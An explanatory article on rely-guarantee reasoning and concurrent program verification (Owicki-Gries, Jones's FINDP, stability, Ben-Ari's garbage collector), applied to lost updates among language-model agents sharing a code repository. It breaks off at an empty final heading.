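# Rely-guarantee reasoning and concurrent separation logic as models for agents sharing a world

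## Programs and agents that change the same things

Rely-guarantee reasoning and concurrent separation logic are two methods for proving that a computer program is correct when several parts of it run at the same time and use the same memory. Cliff Jones developed rely-guarantee reasoning in his 1981 doctoral thesis, and Peter O'Hearn proposed concurrent separation logic in 2004. Both belong to program verification, which treats a program as a mathematical object and proves theorems about it. Unlike a test, which checks the program on some inputs, a proof covers all inputs and all the orders in which the parts can act.

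The same problem now arises with AI agents. Companies run several at once on one code repository, server cluster or document, and the agents spoil each other's work in ways familiar to anyone who has written concurrent programs.

### Interleaving and the lost update

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside other threads and shares memory with them. A scheduler, usually part of the operating system, decides which thread runs when. Most schedulers guarantee little about when a waiting thread will run (Vafeiadis, 2008, *Modular fine-grained concurrency verification*). The threads' steps therefore mix in an order that the programmer does not control, called an interleaving.

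Two threads share a variable x that holds 0, and each runs x := x + 1, where := stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. The processor does this in three steps, by loading x into a register (a small store private to the thread), adding 1 there, and storing the result back in x. The two threads' steps can interleave as follows.

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
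| 1 | loads x, gets 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | loads x, gets 0 | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1 in its register | | 0 |
| 4 | | adds 1 in its register | 0 |
| 5 | stores 1 | | 1 |
| 6 | | stores 1 | 1 |

Two additions have happened but x is 1, an error programmers call a lost update. Each thread takes three steps, and the steps can interleave in twenty ways. Only two of these leave x at 2, the ones where one thread finishes before the other begins. The twenty are not equally likely, and a real program can get most of its additions right. The lecture slides in IIT Madras' *Operating systems* show a program whose two threads increment one counter. The total should be 20,000,000, but one run ended at 19,345,221 and another at 19,221,041.

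What went wrong is an example of interference, a change that someone or something else makes to shared state while a program is running. Anyone or anything that can make such a change is an actor, and a thread's environment is all the other actors.

### Proving one thread, then several

The usual way to state that a program is correct is the Hoare triple, now written {P} C {Q}, which Hoare introduced in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. C is a program. P (the precondition) and Q (the postcondition) are assertions, which are statements about the values of the variables at some moment. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. The triple can hold even if C never finishes.

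A simple triple is {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1}. Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. To find what must hold before the assignment, take the postcondition and put the new value in place of x. Here x = 1 becomes x + 1 = 1, which is the same as x = 0. With the three machine steps spelled out, and r for the register, the proof looks like this:

```
{x = 0}
r := x
{r = 0 and x = 0}
r := r + 1
{r = 1 and x = 0}
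x := r
{x = 1}
```

Each assertion follows from the one above it and the step between them. This is enough for a thread that runs alone. But the assertion "r = 1 and x = 0" depends on x keeping its value while the thread works on its register, and nothing in the thread's code can ensure that. Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) defines an isolated program by this condition. The program's environment does not change, so each variable keeps the value the program last gave it. Hoare listed parallel execution among the things his 1969 axioms did not cover.

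The lost update satisfies the triple {x = 0} ... {x = 1} for both threads, since x ends at 1. When neither update is lost, x ends at 2 and both postconditions are false. Triples that hold for each thread alone need not imply anything useful about the pair. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, give an example where the problem remains even though every assignment is a single indivisible step. Starting from x = 0, the program x := x + 1; x := x + 1 ends with x = 2, and so does x := 2. Running one program after the other gives 2 or 4, depending on the order, but running them in parallel can also give 3, if x := 2 executes between the two additions.

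Susan Owicki's doctoral thesis of 1975 contained what Vafeiadis calls the first tractable proof method for concurrent programs. The published version is by Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*. It has two stages. The programmer first proves each thread as though it ran alone, and writes the proof out as above, with an assertion before every statement. Then comes the test for interference. For every assignment T in one thread, and every assertion R in the proof of another, the programmer must show

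{R and pre(T)} T {R}

where pre(T) is the assertion directly before T in its own thread's proof. In words: if R is true at a moment when T may run, R is still true after T has run. If every pair passes, all the separate proofs remain valid in parallel, and all the postconditions hold together at the end. The two threads of the lost update fail at once. Thread 1 may be at "r = 1 and x = 0" when thread 2 stores 1 in x.

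Owicki and Gries also work through a small program that passes. One thread adds 1 to x and another adds 2, and each addition is indivisible. The second thread can falsify the obvious assertions about the first (x = 0 before, x = 1 after), so the proof uses weaker ones.

| | Before the addition | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Thread that adds 1 | x = 0 or x = 2 | x = 1 or x = 3 |
| Thread that adds 2 | x = 0 or x = 1 | x = 2 or x = 3 |

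The proof requires four checks. One is that adding 2 preserves "x = 0 or x = 2". The addition runs only when its own precondition, "x = 0 or x = 1", is also true. Both conditions hold only when x = 0, so the addition makes x equal to 2 and the assertion still holds. The other three checks work the same way, and 3 is the only value that satisfies both postconditions. If both threads added 1, the same approach would fail, because "x = 0 or x = 1" does not rule out that the other thread has yet to turn a 1 into a 2. Owicki and Gries handle such cases with auxiliary variables, which exist only for the proof and record facts such as which thread has already acted.

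The method requires many checks. A thread with k assignments in a row has k + 1 assertions, so two such threads need 2k(k + 1) checks. That is 4 for the example above, 220 for two threads of ten assignments, and 9,900 for ten threads of ten. Each check is mechanical, so a computer can do much of the work. It is harder to avoid the dependence of each thread's proof on the other threads' code. The value 2 is in the first row of the table only because the other thread adds 2. If its programmer changed that to 5, the proof of the first thread would need rewriting, although its own code had stayed the same. Apt and Olderog note that the test is possible only once all the threads are explicitly there. For Jones, this ruled the method out for developing large programs, since a programmer could build for months on a wrong assumption about the other threads and discover it in a final test. Jones therefore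 had each thread state in advance which changes by others it tolerates and which it may make itself. O'Hearn divided the memory so that most threads never touch the same part.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, the runtime, carries out some of that text as commands. These commands, called tool calls, may read a file, query a database or restart a service. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that most coding and workflow agents now have. Each agent has a private context, which holds its instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The runtime changes this context only by adding to the end. The agent can observe or change anything outside the context only through tool calls.

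A value the agent has read therefore stays unchanged in the context. If someone later changes the file, the model keeps generating from the old contents until the agent rereads the file or the runtime adds a message about the change. This leaves a lot of time for changes, since Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the model's generation at seconds to minutes and a tool's execution at milliseconds. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing, and points out that during generation no lock protects what the agent read and there is no low-overhead way to recheck it. Database theory, by contrast, assumes that a transaction holds its data under a lock or works from a fixed snapshot.

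Agents that change the same file can lose updates. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other repairs a different function, and each writes the whole file back. The later write erases the earlier one, and neither agent gets an error. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in a real agent application, ByteDance's deer-flow, using the project's own regression test. Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten workloads that made them contend for the same state. Without coordination, the agents passed 13% of trials. The workloads were built to provoke conflict, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

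The correspondence with threads is easy to draw up.

| Threads | Agents |
|---|---|
| Thread | Agent (or a person, or an automatic service) |
| Step, such as a load or a store | Tool call |
| Shared memory | Repository, database, cluster, outside services |
| Register | Private context |
| Program text | No counterpart before the run |

The analogy between programs and agents is loose in several places. A tool call often doesn't behave like a program step. Owicki and Gries needed only a single memory reference to be indivisible, whereas one shell command may rewrite dozens of files while other actors are reading them. The outcome of a tool call may also be unclear. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, note that a response can time out after the write has taken effect. An agent that then tries again may create the same entry twice.

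Agents also read far more than they use. Lyu and colleagues mention searches through entire repositories and listings of whole groups of servers. A programmer can usually work out a thread's footprint, the part of the state that it reads or writes, from its code. It is hard to tell which of the thousand lines in an agent's context its next edit will depend on, and therefore which changes by others would matter. But unlike a thread, an agent can read a message about a change and work out whether it affects the task, though it can get that wrong.

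The last row of the table shows the most serious difference. Hoare opens his paper by claiming that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. But an agent's next tool call depends on what the earlier calls returned and on a model whose output can differ between two runs on the same input. Khan's proofs assume that the output does not vary in this way, though Khan acknowledges that deployed models do not fully meet this assumption. Owicki and Gries compare a list of one thread's assertions with a list of another thread's assignments, but for agents neither list exists until the work is over.

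### An invented example

Suppose a company keeps its code in one repository. The folder payments/ contains a function charge(amount), which takes money from a customer's card. The company has started selling abroad, so agent A must change the function to charge(amount, currency) and correct every call to it. Agent B must write a monthly invoice in the folder billing/, and the invoice calls charge. A developer is also working and may edit any file. All three use one test database.

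At 10:00 agent B reads payments/ and begins to write. At 10:01 agent A searches the repository for calls to charge and finds four, none of them in billing/. At 10:02 agent B saves the invoice code, which calls charge(amount), runs the tests for billing/, which pass, and reports success. At 10:03 agent A saves the new function and the four corrected calls, runs the tests for payments/, which also pass, and reports success. The next invoice run fails because charge now needs a currency and the invoice code doesn't pass one. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent renames a function while another is writing code that imports it.

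The agents' tests can also interfere with each other through the database. Suppose agent B's invoice test enters three sample charges and checks their total, while agent A's tests for payments/ empty the table of charges before they start. If A's tests empty the table after B's test has entered the charges but before it checks the total, B's test fails, and B may waste ten minutes trying to fix a correct invoice.

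The test of Owicki and Gries would catch the first failure, because agent A's write makes false an assertion that agent B's work depends on, "charge takes one argument". But whoever hands out the tasks in the morning has no list of agent A's writes or agent B's assertions, and doesn't know what the developer will do after lunch. They do have a task specification for each agent, which states what it is to achieve and within what limits. Agent B's could add the assumption that nobody will change how callers use charge while the invoice is in progress, and agent A's could add a promise about what it will leave alone. Comparing the two would show, before either agent had started, that agent A's task breaks agent B's assumption. Can task specifications state such assumptions and promises exactly enough that someone could check each agent's work by itself, as Jones and O'Hearn made possible for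 threads, when nobody knows in advance what the other actors will do?

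## Rely and guarantee conditions

Agent B assumes that nobody will change how callers use charge, which is a claim about how a later state relates to an earlier one. Hoare's assertions are each true or false of a single state, so they can record that charge takes one argument but not that it still takes whatever it took before. Jones used relations between two states for this, first in the 1981 thesis and then in the 1983 paper. Each relation is a set of pairs, made up of the state before a change and the state after it. The usual notation puts a prime on the later value. The relation x' = x contains every change that leaves x alone, whatever happens to other variables, and x' ≤ x contains every change that does not raise x.

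### The four parts of a specification

A rely-guarantee specification of a program C has four parts, written (P, R, G, Q).

| Part | What it is | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| P, precondition | a set of states | the state in which C starts |
| R, rely condition | a relation | every step of the environment |
| G, guarantee condition | a relation | every step of C |
| Q, postcondition | a set of states | the state once C has finished |

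P and R are assumptions that whoever writes C may depend on, and G and Q are obligations on C. If the environment makes a change outside R, the specification no longer constrains C, just as a Hoare triple does not constrain runs that start outside the precondition. Jones made the postcondition a relation too, so that it could refer to starting values. Many later versions use a set of states instead, which is simpler and does not affect the treatment of interference.

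A run of C is a sequence of states in which each step from one state to the next is taken either by C or by its environment. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, defines C as meeting (P, R, G, Q) if two conditions hold in every run whose first state satisfies P and whose environment steps are all in R. Every step of C must be in G, and Q must hold in every state from the moment C finishes. Q must keep holding because other threads may still be running.

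As a small case, let C be the indivisible addition x := x + 1, with these conditions:

```
P:  x ≥ 0
R:  x' ≥ x
G:  x' = x  or  x' = x + 1
Q:  x ≥ 1
```

In one run x starts at 0, the environment raises it to 5, C makes it 6, and the environment raises it to 9. C meets the specification because in every such run x is at least 0 when the addition happens, and the environment cannot lower it afterwards. A stricter rely allows a stronger postcondition. If P is x = 0 and R is x' = x, the programmer can prove x = 1. If R allows arbitrary changes, the programmer can prove nothing useful about x. G includes x' = x because some program steps, such as testing a condition, change nothing. Amadio shows that the proof rules become unsound if G leaves such steps out.

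The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} is the special case in which the environment changes nothing and C may change anything. Jones made this the default for a specification that doesn't mention interference. An ordinary instruction to an agent, which mentions no other actor, has much the same default reading.

The proof of one thread again has an assertion before every statement, and the programmer checks two things. Each assignment, starting from a state that satisfies the assertion before it, must make a change that is in G. Each assertion must also be stable, meaning that no change in R can make it false. With ten threads of ten assignments, each thread has 11 assertions to check against its rely and 10 assignments to check against its guarantee, which makes 210 checks. Another 90 compare each thread's guarantee with every other thread's rely, for a total of 300. The method of Owicki and Gries needed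 9,900. More importantly, a thread's proof does not depend on the other threads' code. If another thread's programmer replaces "add 2" by "add 5", a proof that relied only on x' ≥ x still holds.

Xu, de Roever and He (1997), in *The rely-guarantee method for verifying shared variable concurrent programs*, combined earlier work into one system of rules. They describe the method as, in a sense, a reformulation of Owicki and Gries's method. The programmer still asks whether other threads can falsify an assertion, but answers by checking the assertion against a relation written in advance.

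### The parallel rule

Suppose two programmers have each proved one thread, and the two threads are to run side by side in an environment that keeps to R. The rule for combining the proofs is:

```
C1 meets (P1, R ∪ G2, G1, Q1)
C2 meets (P2, R ∪ G1, G2, Q2)
---------------------------------------------------
C1 ∥ C2 meets (P1 and P2, R, G1 ∪ G2, Q1 and Q2)
```

The sign ∥ means "in parallel with". The environment of C1 consists of C2 and everything outside the pair, so C1 must tolerate every change in R ∪ G2, meaning every change that is in R or in G2. Each step of the pair is a step of one of the two threads, so it is in G1 or in G2. Both preconditions must hold at the start. Both postconditions hold at the end, since each remains true while the other thread finishes.

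In practice the two programmers write their own rely conditions, R1 and R2, and then check that R1 contains R ∪ G2 and R2 contains R ∪ G1. This is enough because a thread still meets its specification if it tolerates more interference than the specification requires, or makes fewer kinds of changes than it allows.

Hayes and Meinicke (2026), in *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency*, ask when an assumption about outsiders can pass unchanged to each thread of a group. In general it can't, because every thread gains the others as new sources of interference. It can if each thread's own guarantee already lies within the rely. Their example is a parallel sieve for prime numbers. A set s starts with all the numbers from 2 to N, and for each i from 2 to the square root of N one thread removes 2i, 3i, 4i and so on. Each thread has these conditions:

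```
R:  s' ⊆ s
G:  s' ⊆ s, and the change removes only multiples of i
Q:  s contains no multiple 2i, 3i, 4i, ...
```

Every thread's guarantee includes s' ⊆ s, so all the threads can share one rely. The example also shows that guarantees can help prove the final result as well as justify the other threads' relies. An empty set would satisfy every postcondition in the sieve, so the proof that exactly the primes remain depends on the guarantees, which together rule out removing anything but composites.

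### Why the mutual dependence is not circular

C1 satisfies G1 if C2 satisfies G2, and vice versa. This looks like two people who each promise to pay if the other pays, so both can refuse without breaking their promises.

The definition of a run prevents this. An unfinished run counts as a run, so a run may end directly after any step of C1. If every environment step up to that point was in C1's rely, that last step must be in G1. C1 may therefore break its guarantee only after its environment has broken the rely. *Formal Justification of the Rely-Guarantee Paradigm for Shared-Variable Concurrency* (de Boer, Hannemann and de Roever, 1999) gives this order of events as the informal meaning of the specification. In the example of the payers, each would have to keep paying until the other had already defaulted, so neither could default first.

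The proof is by induction on the steps of a run of C1 ∥ C2. The run starts in a state that satisfies P1 and P2, and every step from outside the pair is in R. The claim is that after any number of steps, every step C1 has taken is in G1 and every step C2 has taken is in G2.

1. After no steps there is nothing to check.
2. Suppose the claim holds after n steps, and C1 takes step n + 1. From C1's side, the environment steps so far came either from C2, and were in G2 by the supposition, or from outside, and were in R. So all of them were in R ∪ G2.
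3. Cut the run off after step n + 1. C1 meets (P1, R ∪ G2, G1, Q1), and this shortened run satisfies both of its assumptions. So step n + 1 is in G1.
4. If C2 takes the step, the same argument applies with the names exchanged. If the step comes from outside, it is in R and the claim doesn't concern it.

The claim therefore holds for the whole run. Each thread's rely was true throughout, so Q1 and Q2 hold once both threads have finished. Amadio gives the same proof by contradiction, showing that no step can be the first to break a guarantee.

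Both forms need each failure to happen at some particular step, but a failure to finish has no such step. Suppose one thread waits until a = 1 and then sets b := 1, while the other waits until b = 1 and then sets a := 1, with both variables starting at 0. Each thread finishes if the other does, but both wait forever. Vafeiadis warns that circular reasoning about termination is generally unsound for this reason. Abadi and Lamport worked out when circular reasoning is allowed. It is always allowed for properties that a finite run can violate, such as keeping to G.

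The induction also requires counting every environment step separately. De Boer and colleagues examine a looser reading that records only the thread's own steps and treats whatever happens between two of them as one change. Take x := x + 1, starting from 0, with x' = x + 1 as both rely and guarantee. The environment adds exactly 1 before the addition and 1 after it, so x ends at 3. Two copies of this thread satisfy every condition of the parallel rule, which then yields x = 3 for the pair as well. But the pair takes two steps, and the environment adds 1 before, between and after them, so x ends at 5. Jones had avoided this error by requiring every rely to be transitive, meaning that two allowed changes in a row must amount to an allowed change. The relation x' = x + 1 is not transitive, since two such changes add 2.

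### Two threads searching an array

Jones's main example, FINDP, finds the first position in an array whose value has some property. Take the array A = [3, 8, 5, 12, 7, 10], count positions from 0, and look for the first value that is at least 10. The answer is 3. One thread examines the even positions and another the odd ones. Each publishes a position when it finds a match, x for the even thread and y for the odd one, and both variables start at 6, the length of the array, which stands for "nothing found". The program is close to the one that Wickerson, in *Rely-Guarantee*, uses to find the first positive number:

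```
i := 0;  j := 1;  x := 6;  y := 6

Even thread                      Odd thread
while i < min(x, y) do           while j < min(x, y) do
  if A[i] ≥ 10 then x := i         if A[j] ≥ 10 then y := j
  else i := i + 2                  else j := j + 2

afterwards:  r := min(x, y)
```

A thread that used only its own variable would be correct, but it might keep searching after the other thread had found an earlier match. Here is one possible run. Each row shows a loop test and the work that follows it.

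| Thread | What happens | i | j | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Even | A[0] is 3, moves on | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Odd | A[1] is 8, moves on | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Even | A[2] is 5, moves on | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Odd | A[3] is 12, publishes 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Odd | 3 < 3 is false, stops | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Even | 4 < 3 is false, stops | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The result r is min(6, 3) = 3. If the even thread had made its last test before the odd thread published, it would have read A[4] unnecessarily and then stopped with the same result.

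The relations below follow Jones's, with the two counters added.

| | Even thread | Odd thread |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | even positions of A unchanged; i' = i; x' = x; y' ≤ y | odd positions of A unchanged; j' = j; y' = y; x' ≤ x |
| Guarantee | A' = A; j' = j; y' = y; and either x' = x, or x' < x and A[x'] ≥ 10 | A' = A; i' = i; x' = x; and either y' = y, or y' < y and A[y'] ≥ 10 |

The odd thread's guarantee must imply the even thread's rely. If A' = A, the even positions have not changed. The guarantee and the rely both contain i' = i and x' = x. Under the guarantee, y either stays the same or becomes smaller, so y' ≤ y. The even thread's guarantee implies the odd thread's rely by the same argument with the roles exchanged. If nothing else changes these variables, R contains only steps that leave them unchanged. Both rely conditions allow such steps, so the parallel rule applies.

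The programmer can now prove the even thread without looking at the odd thread's code. Throughout its loop, i is even, every even position below i holds a value under 10, x is at most 6, and if x is below 6 then A[x] ≥ 10. When the loop ends, i ≥ min(x, y) also holds. The odd thread's proof gives the corresponding facts about odd positions. Together, the two proofs show that no position below min(x, y) is a match, and that min(x, y) is a match unless it is 6.

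The condition y' ≤ y makes it safe for the loop to end. In the run above, the even thread stopped at i = 4 because y was 3. If y could go back up to 6, no thread would examine position 4. The condition does not ensure that the loop test is still true when the body starts, because the odd thread may lower y below i after the even thread finds i < min(x, y). Hayes, Meinicke and Jones (2025), in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules*, list this among the ways interference breaks the ordinary rule for loops, which assumes the test is still true at that point. The proof can keep only i < x, since no other thread changes i or x. That is enough, because publishing an index above y does no harm when r is the smaller of x and y.

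Jones's first design had any number of searching tasks and one shared variable t for the best position so far. Every task relied on t' ≤ t and guaranteed to change t only to a smaller matching position. This was difficult to implement. If A[4] were also at least 10, both threads could read t = 6, and the odd one could then write 3, and the even one 4 after it. The odd thread's update would be lost, and the even thread would violate its guarantee by raising t. Jones developed two programs from this design. In one, a separate task manages t and handles one request at a time. The other is the two-variable program, in which min(x, y) replaces t. Its rely requires x to stay fixed while y falls, which doesn't follow from min(x, y) never rising, so Jones had to check the guarantees against the relies again for the new variables.

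### What relations between two states leave out

In the table of relations, the even thread guarantees j' = j, although its code never mentions j, because relations range over the whole state and a guarantee that omits j allows any change to it. Adding a third thread with its own counter c would require both existing guarantees to include c' = c. Zhao notes in *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad* that each new thread forces a revision of every existing specification. Vafeiadis calls the method compositional but not modular, since one can combine finished proofs but can't prove a library procedure once and reuse it everywhere, because its author doesn't know the variables of its future callers. Jones's notation lessened the problem by having each procedure declare which shared variables it may write, with an automatic guarantee that it leaves those it only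 reads unchanged. A fuller solution combines the method with separation logic, so that a thread's relations cover only shared state and needn't mention its private state.

A relation also describes only single changes. Wickerson points out that it omits their order, which thread made each one, and how often each happened. If two threads each run an indivisible x := x + 1 from x = 0, x must end at 2. But the relation x' = x + 1 allows any number of increments, and Wickerson's proof establishes only x ≥ 1. The exact final value can be proved when one thread adds 1 and the other adds 2, as in Owicki and Gries's example, because the guarantees can then list the exact changes: 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 for the first thread, and 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 for the second.

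The remedy, as for Owicki and Gries, is to put the missing history into the state. Amadio adds auxiliary variables p and q, which start at 0. In one indivisible step, thread 1 adds 1 to x and sets p to 1. Thread 2 does the same with q. Suitable relations are

```
G1:  q' = q  and  x' - x = p' - p
G2:  p' = p  and  x' - x = q' - q
```

Every change in either relation preserves x = p + q. Thread 1 ends with p = 1 and thread 2 with q = 1, so x = 2. Since p and q never influence x or any test, the programmer can delete them without changing the result. With auxiliary variables the method is complete, meaning that every true specification has a proof. But Vafeiadis points out that the completeness proofs use a variable that records the entire history of the run, which affects the whole program and removes much of the independence between threads.

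Yatapanage (2026), in *The Complexity of Interference*, studies a program where the missing information is an order, Ben-Ari's garbage collector. A working program, the Mutator, keeps its data in blocks of memory, or nodes, that point to one another. A node is in use if a chain of pointers leads to it from one of a few fixed roots. A second program, the Collector, runs at the same time and frees the nodes that are not in use. With the roots already marked, it goes through all the addresses and marks every node to which a marked node points. It repeats the pass until the number of marked nodes stops rising, and then it frees the unmarked ones. Without further precautions, the following can happen:

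1. The Collector examines node A, which is marked and points to nothing.
2. The Mutator makes A point to node C.
3. The Mutator deletes the pointer from B to C.
4. The Collector examines B, finds no pointer, and finishes the pass without marking anything new.
5. The Collector frees C, to which A still points.

Ben-Ari's algorithm requires the Mutator to mark C after redirecting the pointer and before making any other change. The number of marked nodes then rises, so the Collector makes another pass and C survives. The Collector's rely condition therefore has to express "redirect, then mark, and only then delete". But a rely condition compares the states before and after a block of environment steps, and neither state contains the order of those steps. The Collector may also interrupt the Mutator between the redirection and the marking, so the two may fall in different blocks.

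An auxiliary variable can record which node is waiting to be marked, and the rely condition can then require the Mutator to mark that node before doing anything else. Jones and Yatapanage did this in 2019, but it puts details of the Mutator's procedure into the Collector's specification. Temporal logic, whose formulas describe whole sequences of states, can directly express that a mark follows each redirection. However, the proof must then deal with entire runs, which loses the main attraction of rely-guarantee, reasoning about one step at a time.

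Yatapanage's own solution starts from the reason why the Collector needs the marking. Call a set of nodes finished if no marked node in it points to an unmarked one. The Collector has a set of nodes, "safe", that was finished when the Mutator interrupted, and that it might not visit again. Its rely requires one of two things after the Mutator's changes. Either every unmarked node to which a marked node in "safe" points is also within reach by another route that the Collector has yet to follow, or the number of marked nodes has risen, which forces another pass. The Mutator's programmer doesn't know what is in "safe". So the proof shows that the Mutator's changes have this effect on every finished set of nodes, whichever it is, and then applies the result to "safe". Yatapanage calls the rule "Holds For All":

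```
for every set w:  p(w) before the step, and the step in G_Mutator,
                  imply q(w) across the step
p(safe) and q(safe) imply R_Collector
-------------------------------------------------------------------
if p(safe) held before, every step in G_Mutator is in R_Collector
```

Here p means "is finished", and q is the pair of alternatives just described. The variable for the waiting node remains in the Mutator's conditions but no longer appears in the Collector's. Yatapanage is still putting the proofs into machine-checked form, which is worthwhile for this algorithm because Ben-Ari's proof contained flaws and several later authors made similar mistakes.

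The difficulty depends on how much the state records. Agent A could change charge safely by making the currency optional, then correcting every caller, and only then making it compulsory. These steps must also happen in order, but an ordinary relation is enough here because a search of the repository shows whether any old calls remain. The relation allows the compulsory form only if there are none. It would not cover a call that agent B has composed but not yet saved.

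### Termination

The specification constrains the final state only if the program reaches one. Amadio gives the extreme case of a loop that runs forever and does nothing. It meets a specification whose postcondition is "false" because it never reaches a final state. Jones noted in 1983 that the method did not yet handle deadlock either, as with the two threads that wait for each other's variable.

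Xu and colleagues extended their rules to cover deadlock and termination. The standard argument that a loop running alone terminates uses a variant, an expression that decreases with every pass and cannot decrease forever. Hayes and colleagues point out that other threads can invalidate this argument by increasing the variant, or by reducing it so far that the loop body cannot reduce it further. Their rule therefore requires each pass either to reduce the variant or to establish a condition that ends the loop.

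The even thread of FINDP fits this rule, with 6 − i as the variant. Each pass either finds no match and raises i by 2, or finds one and sets x to i. Setting x to i makes the loop condition i < min(x, y) false, and the odd thread cannot make it true again because its guarantee forbids changing x or i. The odd thread can affect the loop only by lowering y, which can only end the loop sooner.

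## Stability: what stays true while others act

The proof of the even thread kept some facts about the odd thread's variable y and gave up others. Stability decides which ones a proof may keep. A statement P about the state is stable under a rely condition R if every change in R that starts in a state satisfying P also ends in one:

```
for all states s and s':
    if P holds in s, and (s, s') is in R, then P holds in s'
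```

Stability only requires that a statement survive each single change by other threads. Such a statement also survives any number of changes in a row, so the programmer need not know how many steps the other threads take between two steps of the thread being verified. Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson (2010) point out in *Explicit stabilisation for modular rely-guarantee reasoning* that if P1 and P2 are stable, so are "P1 and P2" and "P1 or P2". A relation between variables can also be stable when their separate values are not, as with x = p + q in the program with two auxiliary variables.

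### What a test leaves behind

The loop test of FINDP, the parallel search of an array, compares the even thread's position i with the odd thread's published match y. The statement y ≤ i means that the odd thread has found a match no later than i. It is stable because the odd thread never changes i and can only lower y. The statement i < y, meaning that the odd thread has not yet found such a match, is unstable. In the run shown earlier, it was true with i at 4 and y at 6, then became false when the odd thread published 3.

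The even thread can therefore stop permanently once it finds y ≤ i, whereas i < y may become false right after the thread checks it. Hayes and colleagues treat a similar search in which the threads share a variable called found. "Found is true" is stable and "found is false" is not, so the code has to be correct even if found becomes true just after a thread reads it as false. A thread that finds nothing in its own part must leave found unchanged, because writing "false" could erase another thread's success.

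*Theory FindP*, a machine-checked proof of the array search, has the even thread copy y into a private variable c before the test. The statement i < c then stays true until the thread itself changes i or c, since no other thread can change either. The shared y may decrease, so the only relation between y and c that stays true is y ≤ c.

The same proof lets the definition of a match depend on the shared state. One instance looks for the first number in a list that has no common factor with a number n, which is also in shared memory. The rely condition must then keep both n and the list fixed. Otherwise, another thread could change n and turn a position that the searching thread had already rejected into a match.

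### Weakening a statement until it is stable

An unstable statement P is usually still useful, and Wickerson and colleagues define two ways to turn it into a stable one. The first collects every state that the environment can reach from a state satisfying P, which gives the strongest stable statement that P implies. The second keeps only the states from which the environment can never leave P, which gives the weakest stable statement that implies P. Their example has an integer x that other threads may raise but never lower.

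| P | Strongest stable statement that follows from P | Weakest stable statement that implies P |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | x ≥ 0 | false |
| x ≠ 0 | true | x > 0 |

If other threads can only increase x, a thread that has just set x to 0 can keep relying on x ≥ 0. No thread may rely on x staying 0, because no state ensures it. A thread about to divide by x needs x to stay non-zero, so it must know that x > 0, since others could raise a negative x to 0. The entry "true" means that a thread that knows only that x was once non-zero knows nothing about x now, because others could have raised some negative number to any current value.

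A looser rely gives a weaker postcondition, so callers in different environments need different postconditions for the same library procedure. Suppose a procedure adds 1 to x in one indivisible step, and x starts at X. If nobody else changes x, the procedure ends with x = X + 1. If others may raise x, we can conclude only that x ≥ X + 1. Wickerson and colleagues cover both cases with a single specification, whose postcondition is the strongest stable statement that follows from x = X + 1. Each caller then works out that statement for its own rely.

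The rule requires weakening before the addition to have the same effect as weakening after it. Suppose other threads may change x only from 1 to 2. If x starts at 1, another thread can make it 2 and the procedure can then make it 3. But the assertion x = 2 is already stable under this rely, so weakening only after the addition would leave the incorrect postcondition x = 2. When the rule's requirement isn't met, the specification of a procedure with n steps may need n + 1 weakenings, one for each point at which others can act, and is then about as complicated as the code.

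### Computing the rely from the code

Computers can do some of this work. *Towards automatic stability analysis for rely-guarantee proofs* (Amjad and Bornat, 2009) describes a framework and a prototype for checking stability automatically. In *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain* (2026), Tobler and Smith also compute the rely conditions. Their algorithm records the states in which each thread may write each variable, but ignores the value written.

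Here is a small program of the kind they use to explain it. Its variables may start with any value, and the aim is to prove that r is 0 at the end.

```
Thread 0:  r := 0                     Thread 1:  if z = 1 then
           if z = 0 then                            x := 1
              x := 0
              r := x
```

Thread 1 must not set x to 1 just before thread 0 copies x into r. The algorithm prevents this as follows.

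1. It works through thread 0 as though the thread ran alone, and finds that r = 0 and z = 0 hold when the thread writes x.
2. It turns these assertions into a guarantee. Thread 0 may write r in any state, writes x only when r = 0 and z = 0, and never writes z.
3. It makes this guarantee the rely condition of thread 1. Since thread 0 may change r and then x, two steps together can change x from a state in which r is not 0. The algorithm therefore drops the condition on r and keeps "x changes only when z = 0".
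4. It works through thread 1 under this rely. After the test, z = 1 is stable because thread 0 never writes z. So thread 1 writes x only when z = 1.
5. It works through thread 0 again, now with thread 1's guarantee as the rely. After x := 0, the statement "x = 0 and z = 0" is stable, because thread 1 writes x only when z = 1 and never changes z. The thread therefore copies a 0 into r.

The second pass through thread 0 gives the same assertions as the first, so the algorithm stops. In a program where the second pass weakened the assertions, and therefore the guarantees, the algorithm would repeat the passes until nothing changed.

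Tobler and Smith tried the algorithm on five small programs, four of which they had written themselves. When each assertion could record only one constant value per variable, the algorithm proved two of the five. When an assertion could list alternatives, the better of their two versions proved all five, each in about a hundredth of a second or less. The programming language has no procedure calls or locks and cannot start new threads, so these results are little evidence of how the algorithm would perform on larger software.

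The algorithm also needs the code of every thread. If a script reformats a repository every night, someone could read its code to work out which files it changes and when. Agents and developers have no code from which to work out their changes, so whoever specifies agent B's task has to write B's rely condition by hand.

### What an agent has read

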